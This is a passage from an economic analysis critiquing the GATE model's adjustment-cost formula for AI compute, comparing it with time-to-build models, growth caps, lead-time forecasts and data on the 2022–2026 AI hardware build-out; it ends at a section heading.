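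$$I_Q=\frac{Q}{\chi a_QH}\left[\left(1+\frac{a_QI_qH}{Q}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

$I_Q$ is total spending on capacity, and $I_q$ is what that capacity would have cost without any premium. The timescale $a_Q$ is 2 years and the exponent $\chi$ is 4. New capacity is $I_qH$, so the gross addition rate is $x=I_qH/Q$. Dividing the bill by $I_q$ gives the average cost multiple:

$$\frac{I_Q}{I_q}=\frac{(1+a_Qx)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a_Qx}$$

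The derivative of $I_Q$ with respect to $I_q$ gives the multiple for the last unit installed:

$$\frac{dI_Q}{dI_q}=(1+a_Qx)^{\chi-1}$$

As $x$ approaches zero, both multiples approach 1. With $\chi=2$, the formula is the quadratic one for ordinary capital. The table uses the default values for compute and a depreciation rate of 30%.

| Gross addition rate, $x$ | Change in the stock over a year | Average cost multiple | Marginal cost multiple | Adjustment costs as a share of spending |
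|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Falls by 18% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 0.3 | None | 2.3 | 4.1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | Grows by 22% | 3.8 | 8 | 73% |
| 1 | Doubles | 10 | 27 | 90% |
| 1.5 | Grows 3.3-fold | 21 | 64 | 95% |
| 2 | Grows 5.5-fold | 39 | 125 | 97% |

These costs give the planner a strong reason to build slowly. Adding 100 units to a stock of 100 in one year costs as much as 1,000 units at the base price. Spreading the same additions over two years reduces the cost to the equivalent of 375 units, and over four years to about 200, even if the formula keeps using the original stock of 100. Extra spending also adds little capacity during a boom. When $x$ is 1, doubling the hardware budget raises the amount of new capacity by only 28%.

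The table assumes that the stock grows continuously, but *GATE* solves the model in yearly steps. If the formula uses the stock at the start of each step, doubling the stock in a year takes additions equal to 130% of it, because 30% wears out during the year. Because the formula is so steep, this raises the average multiple from 10 to 16.

The planner's total bill depends on the average multiple, but whether another unit is worth building depends on the marginal multiple. In a competitive market where the whole cost is external, every buyer would pay the marginal cost. When $x$ is 1, chips would sell for 27 times their base price, although the resources used to supply them would cost only 10 times the base price. Suppliers would keep the difference as profit. The marginal column is therefore the right one to compare with market prices when checking GATE.

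### Three doubtful features of the formula

Even when the stock isn't growing and new chips only replace failed ones ($x=0.3$), adjustment costs make up more than half of all spending. Groth argues that these costs should apply to replacement as well as expansion, because firms rarely replace a machine with an identical one and new machines bring new technology. The British data were consistent with this. But the assumption matters far more in GATE than in Groth's work, because compute wears out faster and the exponent is higher. If adjustment costs applied only to additions beyond replacement, doubling the stock in a year would cost about 4.3 times the base price instead of 10.

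The rising cost of fast installation also makes the depreciation rate more important. If chips depreciated at 15% a year instead of 30%, the planner would need half as many replacements and pay a smaller premium on each, so keeping the stock constant would cost only a third as much.

The formula also makes expansion more expensive when chips improve, because it measures additions in operations a year. A chip that does twice as much work counts as two chips' worth of expansion. If hardware efficiency doubles while the budget stays the same, new capacity rises by 44% when $x$ starts at 0.3 and by 28% when $x$ starts at 1. This would make sense if better chips were proportionally harder to manufacture and install, but an improved design can often use the same production lines and the same kind of building. GATE therefore probably understates the benefit of hardware research during a boom.

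The last problem is that GATE double-counts any premium suppliers charged because of rapid expansion. Epoch AI calculates $H$ from the actual sale price of an H100, which already included that premium because the world was expanding its AI hardware quickly at the time. GATE then adds the full adjustment cost. To avoid the double counting, the model would need an estimate of what the chip would have cost without the rapid expansion. Using that lower price would raise the starting value of $H$.

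At the base price, the starting spending of 200 billion dollars a year would buy $2\times10^{29}$ operations a year, 20 times the $10^{28}$ that GATE starts with for running AI. If that $10^{28}$ were the whole stock, the formula would give an $x$ of about 1.3, and adjustment costs would take 94% of the money. Epoch AI reached $10^{28}$ by reducing outside estimates of the world's total AI computing capacity, the higher of which was $3\times10^{29}$. With a stock of that size, the same spending would barely replace the chips that fail. The average cost multiple at the start could be anywhere from about 2 to 16, depending on which chips count as part of the stock.

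### Where the two years and the exponent come from

Epoch AI takes its two-year timescale from VerWey (2021), a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. Epoch AI concludes that the industry can expand substantially in just under two years without extreme costs, and gives a range of 1 to 4 years for $a_Q$.

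But the factory data measure a delay, whereas $a_Q$ determines a price. A factory that takes two years to build might cost the same per chip regardless of how many others are under construction. In GATE's formula, capacity becomes available as soon as the planner pays for it, so the formula does not represent the delay.

The timescale also doesn't have the meaning that Epoch AI gives it. The documentation describes $1/a_Q$ as the rate at which the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant. With $a_Q=2$, that rate is 50% a year. At that rate $a_Qx$ equals 1, and the average multiple is

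$$\frac{2^{\chi}-1}{\chi}$$

whatever the timescale. For the quadratic formula this is 1.5, which is arguably where costs start to become significant. For an exponent of 4 it is 3.75. To keep the average premium down to 10% at additions of 50% a year, $a_Q$ would have to be about 0.13 years, or less than seven weeks. Epoch AI seems to have carried over an interpretation that roughly suits ordinary capital to a much steeper formula.

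The exponent has even less evidence behind it. Epoch AI assumes that chips are substantially harder to scale than ordinary capital, because they depend on advanced lithography, packaging and specialised chemicals, and so picks a range of 3 to 5 instead of the usual 2. That ordering is plausible, but it gives no reason to choose 4 over 2.5 or 6. The choice has a large effect when the stock is doubling every year ($x=1$), as the average cost multiples show:

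| Timescale, $a_Q$ | $\chi=3$ | $\chi=4$ | $\chi=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 2 years | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 4 years | 10 | 39 | 156 |

Within Epoch AI's ranges, doubling the computing stock in a year can cost from 2.3 to 156 times the base price. *GATE* acknowledges that these costs are highly uncertain.

Studies of earlier computer investment disagree about the size of its adjustment costs. Groth found significant adjustment costs for buildings, machinery and vehicles, but only small and imprecise ones for computers, software and telecommunications equipment. American studies that Groth discusses found higher costs for computers than for other investment. Mun (2002) found that each dollar spent on computers brought 35 to 60 cents of internal adjustment costs, compared with about 9 cents for ordinary investment. Kiley (1999) noted that hardware made up only 20% to 40%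 of what companies spent on new computer systems, with the rest going to software, training and support. Groth objects that some of this spending, such as software, is itself investment.

All three studies measure what it costs a firm to put computers to use. A British bank in the 1990s could buy as many computers as it liked without affecting the world price, so its experience is weak evidence of what happens when the whole world wants more chips at once. The British industries were also expanding more slowly than GATE's planner might. Their yearly investment in computers and related equipment averaged about 50% of the existing stock, or an $x$ of 0.5. GATE's costs at an $x$ of 1 or 2 are extrapolated entirely from the shape of the formula.

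### When the cost depends on changes in investment

GATE's premium depends on how much capacity the world adds this year relative to the stock. Many models of the business cycle instead make the cost depend on how much investment has changed since the last period. Groth and Khan describe the usual version, due to Christiano and colleagues (2005):

$$K_{t+1}=(1-\delta)K_t+\left[1-S\!\left(\frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}}\right)\right]I_t$$

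$S$ is the share of investment that fails to become capital. It is zero when investment stays the same and rises when investment goes up or down. For small changes it is approximately

$$S\approx\frac{\kappa}{2}\left(\frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}}-1\right)^2$$

where a higher $\kappa$ means that changes cost more.

The two kinds of cost give different results when investment jumps and then stays at its new level. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing capacity and has been replacing the 30 that fail each year, then starts installing 60 every year. GATE's formula, applied to the stock at the start of each year, gives an average multiple that jumps from 2.3 to 4.7, then falls to 3.4 in the second year and 2.9 in the third. It falls because the stock grows and the same 60 units become a smaller share of it, and it approaches 2.3 again as the stock nears 200. If the cost instead depends on changes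 in investment and $\kappa$ is 0.5, a quarter of the first year's investment is wasted, and there is no premium from the second year on.

In a boom where both investment and the stock double every year, neither premium fades. GATE's average multiple stays at 10, and with a $\kappa$ of 0.5, the other formula implies that a quarter of investment is wasted every year. The two differ mainly at the start and end of the boom. GATE's multiple does not depend on earlier values of $x$, so a planner who suddenly raises $x$ from 0.3 to 1 pays the same multiple as one who has kept it at 1 for a decade. The planner can also stop building without penalty. Under the other formula, which puts costs on changes in investment, a planner who expects a boom has reason to start raising spending early and to wind it down gradually.

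The argument from chip factories fits this second kind of cost better. A factory that made a million chips last year can make another million this year without expanding. Raising output to two million is expensive because it takes another factory. If this is the main reason compute is hard to expand, GATE overstates the cost of sustaining high chip production and may understate the cost of reaching it suddenly.

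For ordinary industries, however, the evidence favours GATE's approach. *Investment adjustment costs* (Groth and Khan, 2007) fitted a model containing both kinds of cost to British and American industry data. The estimated weight on changes in investment was close to zero in every industry.

In their later study, Groth and Khan looked only at the cost of changing investment, in 18 American manufacturing industries between 1949 and 2000. In the version where the cost is external, they obtained usable values of $\kappa$ for 16 industries, ranging from 0.027 to 0.84. The estimates for the other two had the wrong sign, and one of these was industrial machinery, which includes computer makers. If the quadratic approximation held for large changes, doubling investment in a year would waste between 1% and 42% of it, with a figure of about 3% for electrical equipment, the group that includes chipmakers.

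Models of the whole economy imply much higher costs than the industry data do. In the industry data, a temporary 1% rise in the value of installed capital increases investment by about 15% on average, compared with at most 1.8% in the economy-wide studies that Groth and Khan compare. They suspect that combining industries explains part of the gap, but could not account for the rest. Even so, the economy-wide estimates are low compared with GATE's. Christiano and colleagues' benchmark implies a $\kappa$ of 2.5 for quarterly changes, so doubling investment over a year in four equal percentage steps would waste only about 4.5% of it.

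These percentages are not reliable forecasts for AI hardware. Groth and Khan removed long-run trends from their data, so their estimates describe ordinary business cycles. The approximation also breaks down for large increases in investment. With a $\kappa$ of 0.84, it implies that raising investment slightly more than 2.5-fold in a year would waste all of it. Still, the estimates suggest that an analogy with ordinary capital is not enough to justify assuming a 90% loss from doubling the compute stock in a year.

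## Construction delays and limits on supply

In GATE, a planner who pays enough can install any amount of computing capacity immediately. Economists have two other ways to model a supply chain that responds with a delay. Under *time to build*, capacity arrives a fixed time after the order, however much the buyer pays. Under a *growth cap*, suppliers can raise their yearly output no faster than a set rate, even if buyers offer more.

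### One order under three assumptions

A hypothetical company wants 100 more units of capacity at a base price of one dollar each. Under the rising cost curve, installing *n* units in a year adds a premium of *n*²/200 dollars, as in the previous section. Under time to build, construction takes two years and the company pays half the price each year. Under the growth cap, suppliers can deliver 20 units in the first year and raise their output by at most 50% a year after that.

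| Assumption | Dollars spent in years 1, 2, 3, 4 | Units in use at the end of years 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising cost, all in one year | 150, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 150 |
| Rising cost, spread over two years | 62.50, 62.50, 0, 0 | 50, 100, 100, 100 | 125 |
| Two years to build | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 100, 100 | 100 |
| Growth cap of 50% | 20, 30, 45, 5 | 20, 50, 95, 100 | 100 |

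The results under the three assumptions differ more when the order doubles to 200 units. With the rising cost curve, installing everything in one year costs 400 dollars instead of 150. With time to build, the order costs 200 dollars and still arrives at the end of year two. Under the growth cap, the last units arrive in year five instead of year four.

A growth cap is an extreme case of a rising cost curve, in which the premium is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it, but no cost curve can reproduce a fixed delay. If several buyers compete for the capped output, the price rises until some drop out, and suppliers earn more without producing more.

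A fixed delay also does not change the growth rate. If orders double every year and take two years to fill, capacity still doubles every year, but at a quarter of the level it would have reached without the delay. Buyers who foresee the demand can order two years early and avoid that loss. Delays therefore do the most harm when demand is unexpected, or when they get longer as projects grow.

### Evidence from ordinary investment

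The idea that capital takes time to build became standard in economics through Kydland and Prescott's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982). In their model of the American economy, each stage of construction uses up resources, but ships and factories count as productive capital only once they are finished. They also argued that models in which capital takes a single period to build are inadequate, even with adjustment costs.

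Kydland and Prescott's model fitted postwar data surprisingly well for one with so few parameters, though time to build may have contributed little to the fit. Christiano and Todd report in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1996) that when Kydland and Prescott cut the construction time from four quarters to one, the simulated business cycles stayed much the same. Altug's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) estimated a very similar model and got conflicting results. That model left much of the variation in investment in structures and equipment unexplained.

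Christiano and Todd think the planning phase matters more than the total length of a project. In a 1960 survey of major industrial projects, the average project took 22 months from the first drawings to completion, and construction began after seven months. Planning is cheap compared with building. In a later study of 25 projects, after three months every project had spent less than 5% of its total cost.

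A company that decides to expand therefore can't raise its spending much at first, because it has nothing ready to build. The two-year project in the table above is unrealistic in this respect, because it costs 50 dollars in its first year. During a boom, recorded spending will lag behind the decisions that caused it. Christiano and Todd cite a study of 15 industries that put the average lag at between six and 12 quarters.

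### Larger projects take longer

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho applied this kind of reasoning to AI in an analysis for Epoch AI. They define *lead time* as the time between planning a project to build a new AI model and deploying that model. Larger expansions have longer lead times because they run into slower parts of the supply chain.

| What the laboratory has to do | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
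|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under 30 million dollars | About zero |
| Buy chips | 30 million to 1 billion dollars | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | 3 billion dollars | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 10–30 billion dollars | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory significantly upgraded | 30 billion dollars | 2 years |
| Have a new cutting-edge chip factory built | 300 billion dollars | 4–5 years |

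Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice. Buying tens of thousands takes longer because the buyer has to negotiate the order and wait for delivery. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its supercomputers. Upgrading a chip factory means waiting 12 to 18 months for new equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, and then installing it and getting it to work reliably.

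Edelman and Ho's figure for a new factory is more than twice the two-year construction time on which GATE bases its adjustment timescale, because they also count permits, other preparation, and part of the time a new factory needs to reach full output.

Edelman and Ho summarise the table with a rounded best guess that each tenfold expansion adds about a year to the lead time. The midpoints in the table rise from 1.5 years at 3 billion dollars to 4.5 years at 300 billion, or a year and a half per tenfold expansion. Elsewhere in the analysis, they use eight months.

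Edelman and Ho then apply the rule to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion of computing capacity in 2025 and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect one around 2035.

The rule alone would add only 1.8 years to the lead time, not five, because $1 trillion is about 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold expansions. If OpenAI placed its orders on the original schedule and received them late, the cluster would arrive in about 2032.

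The delay reaches five years if each round of expansion has to wait for the one before. Suppose each 2.2-fold round would have taken a year on the old trend. Every round lengthens the lead time by another 0.34 years, since $\log_{10}2.2\approx0.34$. The extra waits over five rounds are then

$$0.34\times(1+2+3+4+5)\approx5.1\text{ years}$$

The same calculation gives a delay of 3.4 years at eight months per tenfold expansion. At four months, which Edelman and Ho also consider plausible, it gives 1.7 years.

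The forecast is for a laboratory's total computing capacity. Edelman and Ho think leading laboratories could still increase training computation faster than that, fivefold a year for another year or two, by giving training a larger share of their chips. That would leave a smaller share for experiments, so better algorithms might become harder to find well before training runs stopped growing.

### Why investors would wait

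The forecast assumes that investors finish one round of expansion before starting the next. Edelman and Ho attribute this to enormous costs and uncertain returns. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis already needed nearly 10 billion dollars of hardware, and a thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much. An investor can limit losses by expanding tenfold, seeing whether customers pay for the resulting products, and only then expanding again.

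For example, an investor with a 3-billion-dollar data centre might want to expand to 300 billion dollars. Ordering everything at once takes about four and a half years, because that is how long a new chip factory takes to build. Trying a 30-billion-dollar expansion first takes about two and a half years, and the full expansion then takes another four and a half, for a total of seven. But if the products don't sell, the investor loses 30 billion dollars instead of 300 billion.

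A simple calculation shows when the trial is worth the wait. Let $p$ be the chance that the full project would be worthless, $r$ its yearly profit as a share of its cost if it works, and $D$ the length of the trial in years. Ignoring interest and the cost of the trial itself, the trial saves the whole investment with probability $p$ and gives up $D$ years of profit with probability $1-p$. It is worthwhile if

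$$p>\frac{rD}{1+rD}$$

With a profit of 20% a year and a trial of two and a half years, the chance of failure has to be above a third. If the trial took only six months, a 9% chance would be enough.

This exposes a weakness in the argument from lead times. A longer wait slows investors who insist on evidence, but it also makes evidence more expensive and gives some of them a reason to go ahead without it. Fear of losing the market to a rival would also push them to go ahead. The argument is stronger for companies that depend on outside funding, because they may be unable to raise 300 billion dollars without results to show. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise 7 trillion dollars for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

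Investors may also be able to judge returns before a product is deployed. Edelman and Ho mention tests that better reflect the economic value of AI systems, and scaling laws that would predict productivity the way existing ones predict performance. Either would shorten $D$ without faster construction.

### Could companies build faster?

xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, with more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, in 122 days. A project of that size normally takes one to two years. So construction time isn't fixed, and a company in enough of a hurry can cut it by more than half. To the extent that money achieves this, a delay turns back into an adjustment cost. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that there is little evidence on how much time extra spending can save.

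But the example is weak evidence about much larger projects. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, made 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so xAI needed only 5% to 10% of a year's output. An expansion costing 300 billion dollars might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips. Its lead time depends on the slowest necessary step, so building a data centre in four months instead of 18 would not remove the wait for the chip factory.

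Phased construction can bring part of a large project into use early. If a campus has ten buildings that take 18 months each, and work on a new one starts every three months, the first opens after 18 months and the last after 45. The owner earns revenue from the first building for more than two years before the last one opens, and gets earlier evidence about demand. Edelman and Ho chose a fairly low estimate for very large data centres partly for this reason. They also note that builders may want to find the problems in the first buildings before starting on the others, which limits the benefit of phasing.

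Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money to build. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Edelman and Ho expect them to be less of an obstacle now. The average project in the 1960 survey took 22 months, but would have taken 15 if the company had finished its plans in advance. Those plans would have cost little even if the company never used them.

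Early preparation has to cover power and chips as well as buildings. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity by planning three to five years ahead. At the time, the supply of AI chips depended mainly on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors together. A laboratory that prepares its own site early gains little unless its suppliers also expand early.

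Automation is the most speculative way to build faster. Robots might speed up construction, and AI systems might improve the designs. This could matter a great deal late in a transition to full automation, but factories would first have to produce the robots in large numbers, so automation is a weak reason to expect shorter lead times in the next few years.

Edelman and Ho conclude that companies can't shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown. There is good evidence for longer lead times at the scale of new chip factories. The five-year delay is much less certain, because it also assumes that investors wait for results at every round.

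GATE does not model these delays. Edelman and Ho say in a note that such models "do not very explicitly model serial time bottlenecks", and that the slowdown they expect would moderate the economic effects GATE predicts. GATE also adds computation to the largest training run continuously, on the grounds that the latest additions make up most of the total when budgets grow exponentially. That is a reasonable way to measure the size of a training run, but it leaves out the months it takes to train an AI system before it can be used.

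Adding a fixed construction time to GATE might change its results less than expected, because by default its planner foresees demand and would order capacity early. The boom would start later by roughly the length of the delay and then proceed much as before.

### Davidson's limits on growth

Tom Davidson's 2023 model uses growth caps instead. His full *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that once investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential, manufacturing replaces willingness to pay as the limit on the supply of computation. The report treats spending on computation as a count of chips and ignores any rise in their price.

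The cap on worldwide spending is a continuous growth rate of about 22% a year. Davidson would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. He bases the central figure on four comparisons:

| Comparison | Growth per year | Range Davidson draws from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
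| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% | 10–25% |

The 22% is the average of the midpoints of the last three ranges. Davidson calls his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Munitions are an encouraging precedent because demand was almost unlimited, but countries could convert existing factories to make them, and they cannot do this for advanced chips.

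The growth cap in the last row is calculated from the time it takes to build a factory. If the staff of each existing factory can help to build one more in $T$ years, the number of factories doubles every $T$ years, which is a growth rate of $\ln2/T$. That is 35% a year when $T$ is two years and 14% when it is five. Edelman and Ho's lead time of four to five years for a new factory would give 14% to 17%. Davidson considers the doubling assumption aggressive. The cap isn't firm, however, since a chipmaker with enough trained staff and equipment could build several factories at once.

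GATE would allow capacity to grow at Davidson's rate, but the average unit would cost nearly four times its base price. GATE's planner can pay even more to expand capacity faster, while in Davidson's model extra money cannot directly raise the rate. His cap does rise with economic growth, so if AI raises that growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on computation also grows four percentage points faster.

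Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a time, as in Edelman and Ho's analysis. Davidson guesses that the largest run's share of the world's computation would triple each year after the wake-up until it reached a limit, which is about 10% in the full report. Starting from 1%, the share would reach that limit in about two years. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, apart from improvements in the chips.

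Davidson also caps spending on computation at 10% of world output, and spending on the largest training run at about 1%. After the wake-up, human and capital inputs to hardware research grow by 17% a year, and human labour in software research grows by 25%. The model includes a delay between hardware research and the production of better chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build factories first. But it omits other delays, such as the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it.

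A cap based on the whole chip industry can be too low for AI chips, because their production can grow by displacing other products. A commenter on the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimated that AI used 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production, and that AI chip production could grow by about 65% a year while there was capacity left to take over. After that, growth would depend on new factories, and the commenter's central guess was 30% a year. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028.

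The post argues that money will run out first. The cost of the largest training systems was rising 2.35-fold a year, which would take it to 140 billion dollars in 2028 and 770 billion in 2030. The post describes 770 billion as unaffordable unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stopped growing, training computation would increase only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase projected for 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

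Chip prices could help show whether factories or funding is the limit. If factories are the limit, buyers compete for scarce chips and suppliers' profit margins stay high. If funding is the limit, orders weaken and margins should fall. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thought data centres could become 30% to 60% cheaper if NVIDIA lost most of its margin. That would soften a funding slowdown without ending it, because the margin can be removed only once. At 1.4-fold growth a year, even a 60% cut equals less than three years of progress.

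## How the build-out of 2022 to 2026 compares with the models

AI computing capacity grew much faster between 2022 and 2026 than the ordinary capital that economists used to estimate adjustment costs. The period is therefore a good test of GATE's cost formula and of Edelman and Ho's forecast that longer lead times would soon slow the leading laboratories.

### Stock and additions

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, though its headline described this as growth in total capacity. In October, Epoch AI found that these quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The January estimate is higher mainly because it fits a single trend to both the 2023 surge and the slower growth that followed.

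The stock of computing capacity and the yearly additions to it grow at the same rate only if growth is steady. After a surge in additions, the stock is still small compared with what is added each year, so it can grow faster than additions for a while. The table shows the two separately, using Epoch AI's quarterly data on chip sales and prices for 2023 to 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100. The stock figures subtract depreciation at 30% a year, the rate used in GATE.

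| Year | Capacity added (million H100-equivalents) | Spending on chips (billion 2025 dollars) | Chip cost per H100-equivalent | Stock at year end (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 39 | $29,500 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 120 | $24,000 | 5.5 |
| 2025 | 15.7 | 196 | $12,500 | 17.9 |

By this calculation the stock grew fourfold in 2024 and 3.3-fold in 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a similar total for January 2026. Growth has slowed since then. A November item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. The absolute amounts are still very large. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than all the chipmakers in the table sold in 2023.

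Growth in spending slowed earlier than growth in capacity. Spending tripled in 2024 but rose only 63% in 2025, while performance per dollar rose 91%, so better chips contributed more to that year's growth in capacity than extra money did. According to Epoch AI, growth in Nvidia's revenue from computing chips and systems also slowed, from 3.4-fold in the year to January 2024 to 2.6-fold in the year after.

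The largest single data centre has grown at about the same pace as the stock. Epoch AI, which tracks individual sites, found that the record capacity doubled every seven months from August 2024, when a Google site had 80,000 H100-equivalents, to the end of May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus had 760,000. By November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest. The record for electric power doubled only every ten months. Capacity therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computation per watt must have improved by about 40% a year.

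Total investment is much larger than spending on chips because it also includes buildings, networks and power equipment. Five American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) do most of it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending at 140.6 billion dollars in the last quarter of 2025 and 156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This is a rise of 11% in one quarter, which would be about 50% over a year if it continued at the same rate. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives an expected total of nearly 700 billion dollars for 2026.

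### GATE's formula against actual prices

GATE's cost multiple depends on the gross addition rate, $x$, which is the growth rate of the stock plus depreciation. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, $x$ is $\ln3.3+0.3\approx1.49$, and the default formula gives an average unit cost of 21 times the base price. If it grows 2.5-fold, $x$ is about 1.22 and the multiple is 14.

These multiples imply that the computing capacity added in 2025 would have cost an implausible 10 trillion dollars or so, close to a tenth of world output, whereas buyers paid 196 billion dollars for the chips. GATE's base price of one dollar for $10^{18}$ operations a year equals about 31,500 dollars per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 15.7 million units added that year would have cost 495 billion dollars without any premium.

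The chips are only part of the cost, and GATE's formula is meant to cover data centres too. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost 35 billion dollars and has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s. That is 50,000 dollars per H100-equivalent, including some spending on buildings that will outlast several generations of chips. Even if every unit added in 2025 had cost that much, the total would have been about 785 billion dollars. The true cost per unit was probably between 12,500 and 50,000 dollars, a range that includes GATE's base price. At the top of that range, the premium over the base price would be perhaps 60%, compared with the 2,000% that the formula predicts.

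GATE begins 2025 with a computing stock that can perform $10^{28}$ operations a year for running AI. The 5.5 million H100-equivalents in the table can perform about $1.7\times10^{29}$, or 17 times as many. This larger figure is within the range of the outside estimates that Epoch AI scaled down to set GATE's starting stock.

If $10^{28}$ is taken as the whole stock, GATE's starting budget of 200 billion dollars makes the stock grow about 2.7-fold in a year. That rate looks realistic, but the base is so small that the growth adds well under a million H100-equivalents. With a stock of $1.7\times10^{29}$, the same budget gives an $x$ of only 0.4, and the stock grows by 10%. Suppliers would then have delivered about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in 2025, a seventh of the actual number. The effects of the low starting stock and the high adjustment cost largely cancel in the first year's growth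 rate, so a user who checked only that rate would not notice a problem.

Part of that sevenfold gap comes from better chips. GATE's base price is that of an H100, and the average chip sold in 2025 cost 60% less per unit of performance. Putting the 2025 price into the formula raises the additions to about 3.4 million. The remaining gap, a factor of nearly five, must come from the adjustment cost.

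The price of a single type of chip provides a second test that doesn't require knowing the base price. Growth of the stock slowed from fourfold in 2024 to 3.3-fold in 2025. In GATE, that lowers the marginal multiple, which is the one a buyer in a competitive market would pay, from about 84 to 63, so the price of an H100 should have fallen by a quarter. In Epoch AI's price series, it fell by 7%, from $28,000 to $26,000, and competition from newer chips probably explains some of that drop. Each price represents a whole year, so the series could miss short spikes, but it should show a premium as large and as variable as GATE's.

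### How much of the price is scarcity

One defence of GATE is that its base price, taken from H100 sales, already includes some of the adjustment cost. Nvidia earns a high margin, and some of it may exist only because customers want more chips than the company can supply. If so, the true multiple is larger than a comparison with that price implies.

Comparing Google's chips with Nvidia's helps to estimate the scarcity premium. Google designs its own chips and buys them from manufacturing partners, so Epoch AI prices them at what Google pays, which includes the partners' margins but not Nvidia's larger one. In late 2025, computing power equivalent to one H100 cost about $4,400 with Google's TPU v6e and about $11,200 with Nvidia's GB300. If the whole difference were a scarcity premium, the multiple would be about 2.5.

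That estimate is too high to the extent that Nvidia's margin reflects its software, chip designs or market power, which would remain in a slower build-out, and too low if Google's partners were also charging more because memory and packaging were scarce. It also relies on peak performance from specification sheets, and chips differ in how much of their peak they reach in practice. But no plausible correction produces GATE's numbers. For a marginal multiple of 63 to be right, a B300 chip that sells for about 43,000 dollars would have to cost less than 700 dollars in a slower build-out.

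A premium of 2.5 at an $x$ of 1.5 fits milder settings. GATE's defaults for ordinary capital, an exponent $\chi$ of 2 and an adjustment timescale of one year, give a marginal multiple of exactly 2.5 at that rate. Keeping the exponent at 4 would require a timescale of about 12 weeks instead of two years. One observation can't show which parameter is wrong, only that the default combination of 4 and two years is much too steep for the growth rates seen so far.

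### Planning ahead and borrowed capacity

Another possible explanation is that suppliers saw the boom coming and prepared for it. In that case, a formula in which the cost depends on *changes* in investment would work better than GATE's. With the version set out earlier and a $\kappa$ of 0.5, the 63% rise in chip spending in 2025 would waste about a tenth of that year's chip spending, which is compatible with the price data.

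Planning explains the build-out in 2025 better than in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and hardly anyone had planned for the demand that followed. Quarterly additions of computing capacity still roughly quadrupled between the first and last quarters of 2023, too soon for any chip factory started in response to contribute. Yet an H100 cost about 30,000 dollars that year, only 7% more than in 2024.

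Chipmakers could expand this quickly because AI used a small part of a very large industry. TSMC could make AI chips on production lines that had been making processors for phones and computers. GATE divides new AI capacity by the existing stock of AI capacity, which was tiny in 2023, so the expansion is extreme by its formula even though it was modest compared with the output of the whole chip industry.

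Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the supply of logic dies (the processors themselves), limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to a March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. GATE's timescale, which Epoch AI based on factory construction, therefore describes a stage of production that was not limiting supply.

The data from 2022 to 2026 are good evidence that GATE's formula is wrong for the build-out so far. They are weaker evidence about a build-out ten times larger, because costs could still rise steeply once AI uses most of the industry's advanced production and growth depends on new factories.

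The same reasoning applies to Davidson's cap of 22% a year on growth in worldwide spending on computation. In the continuous rates he uses, spending on AI chips grew by about 113% in 2024 and 49% in 2025, both above the 40% that would have surprised him. The cap was clearly too low for AI hardware while that hardware could displace other products, but the cap may still be reasonable afterwards.

### Shortages that prices don't show

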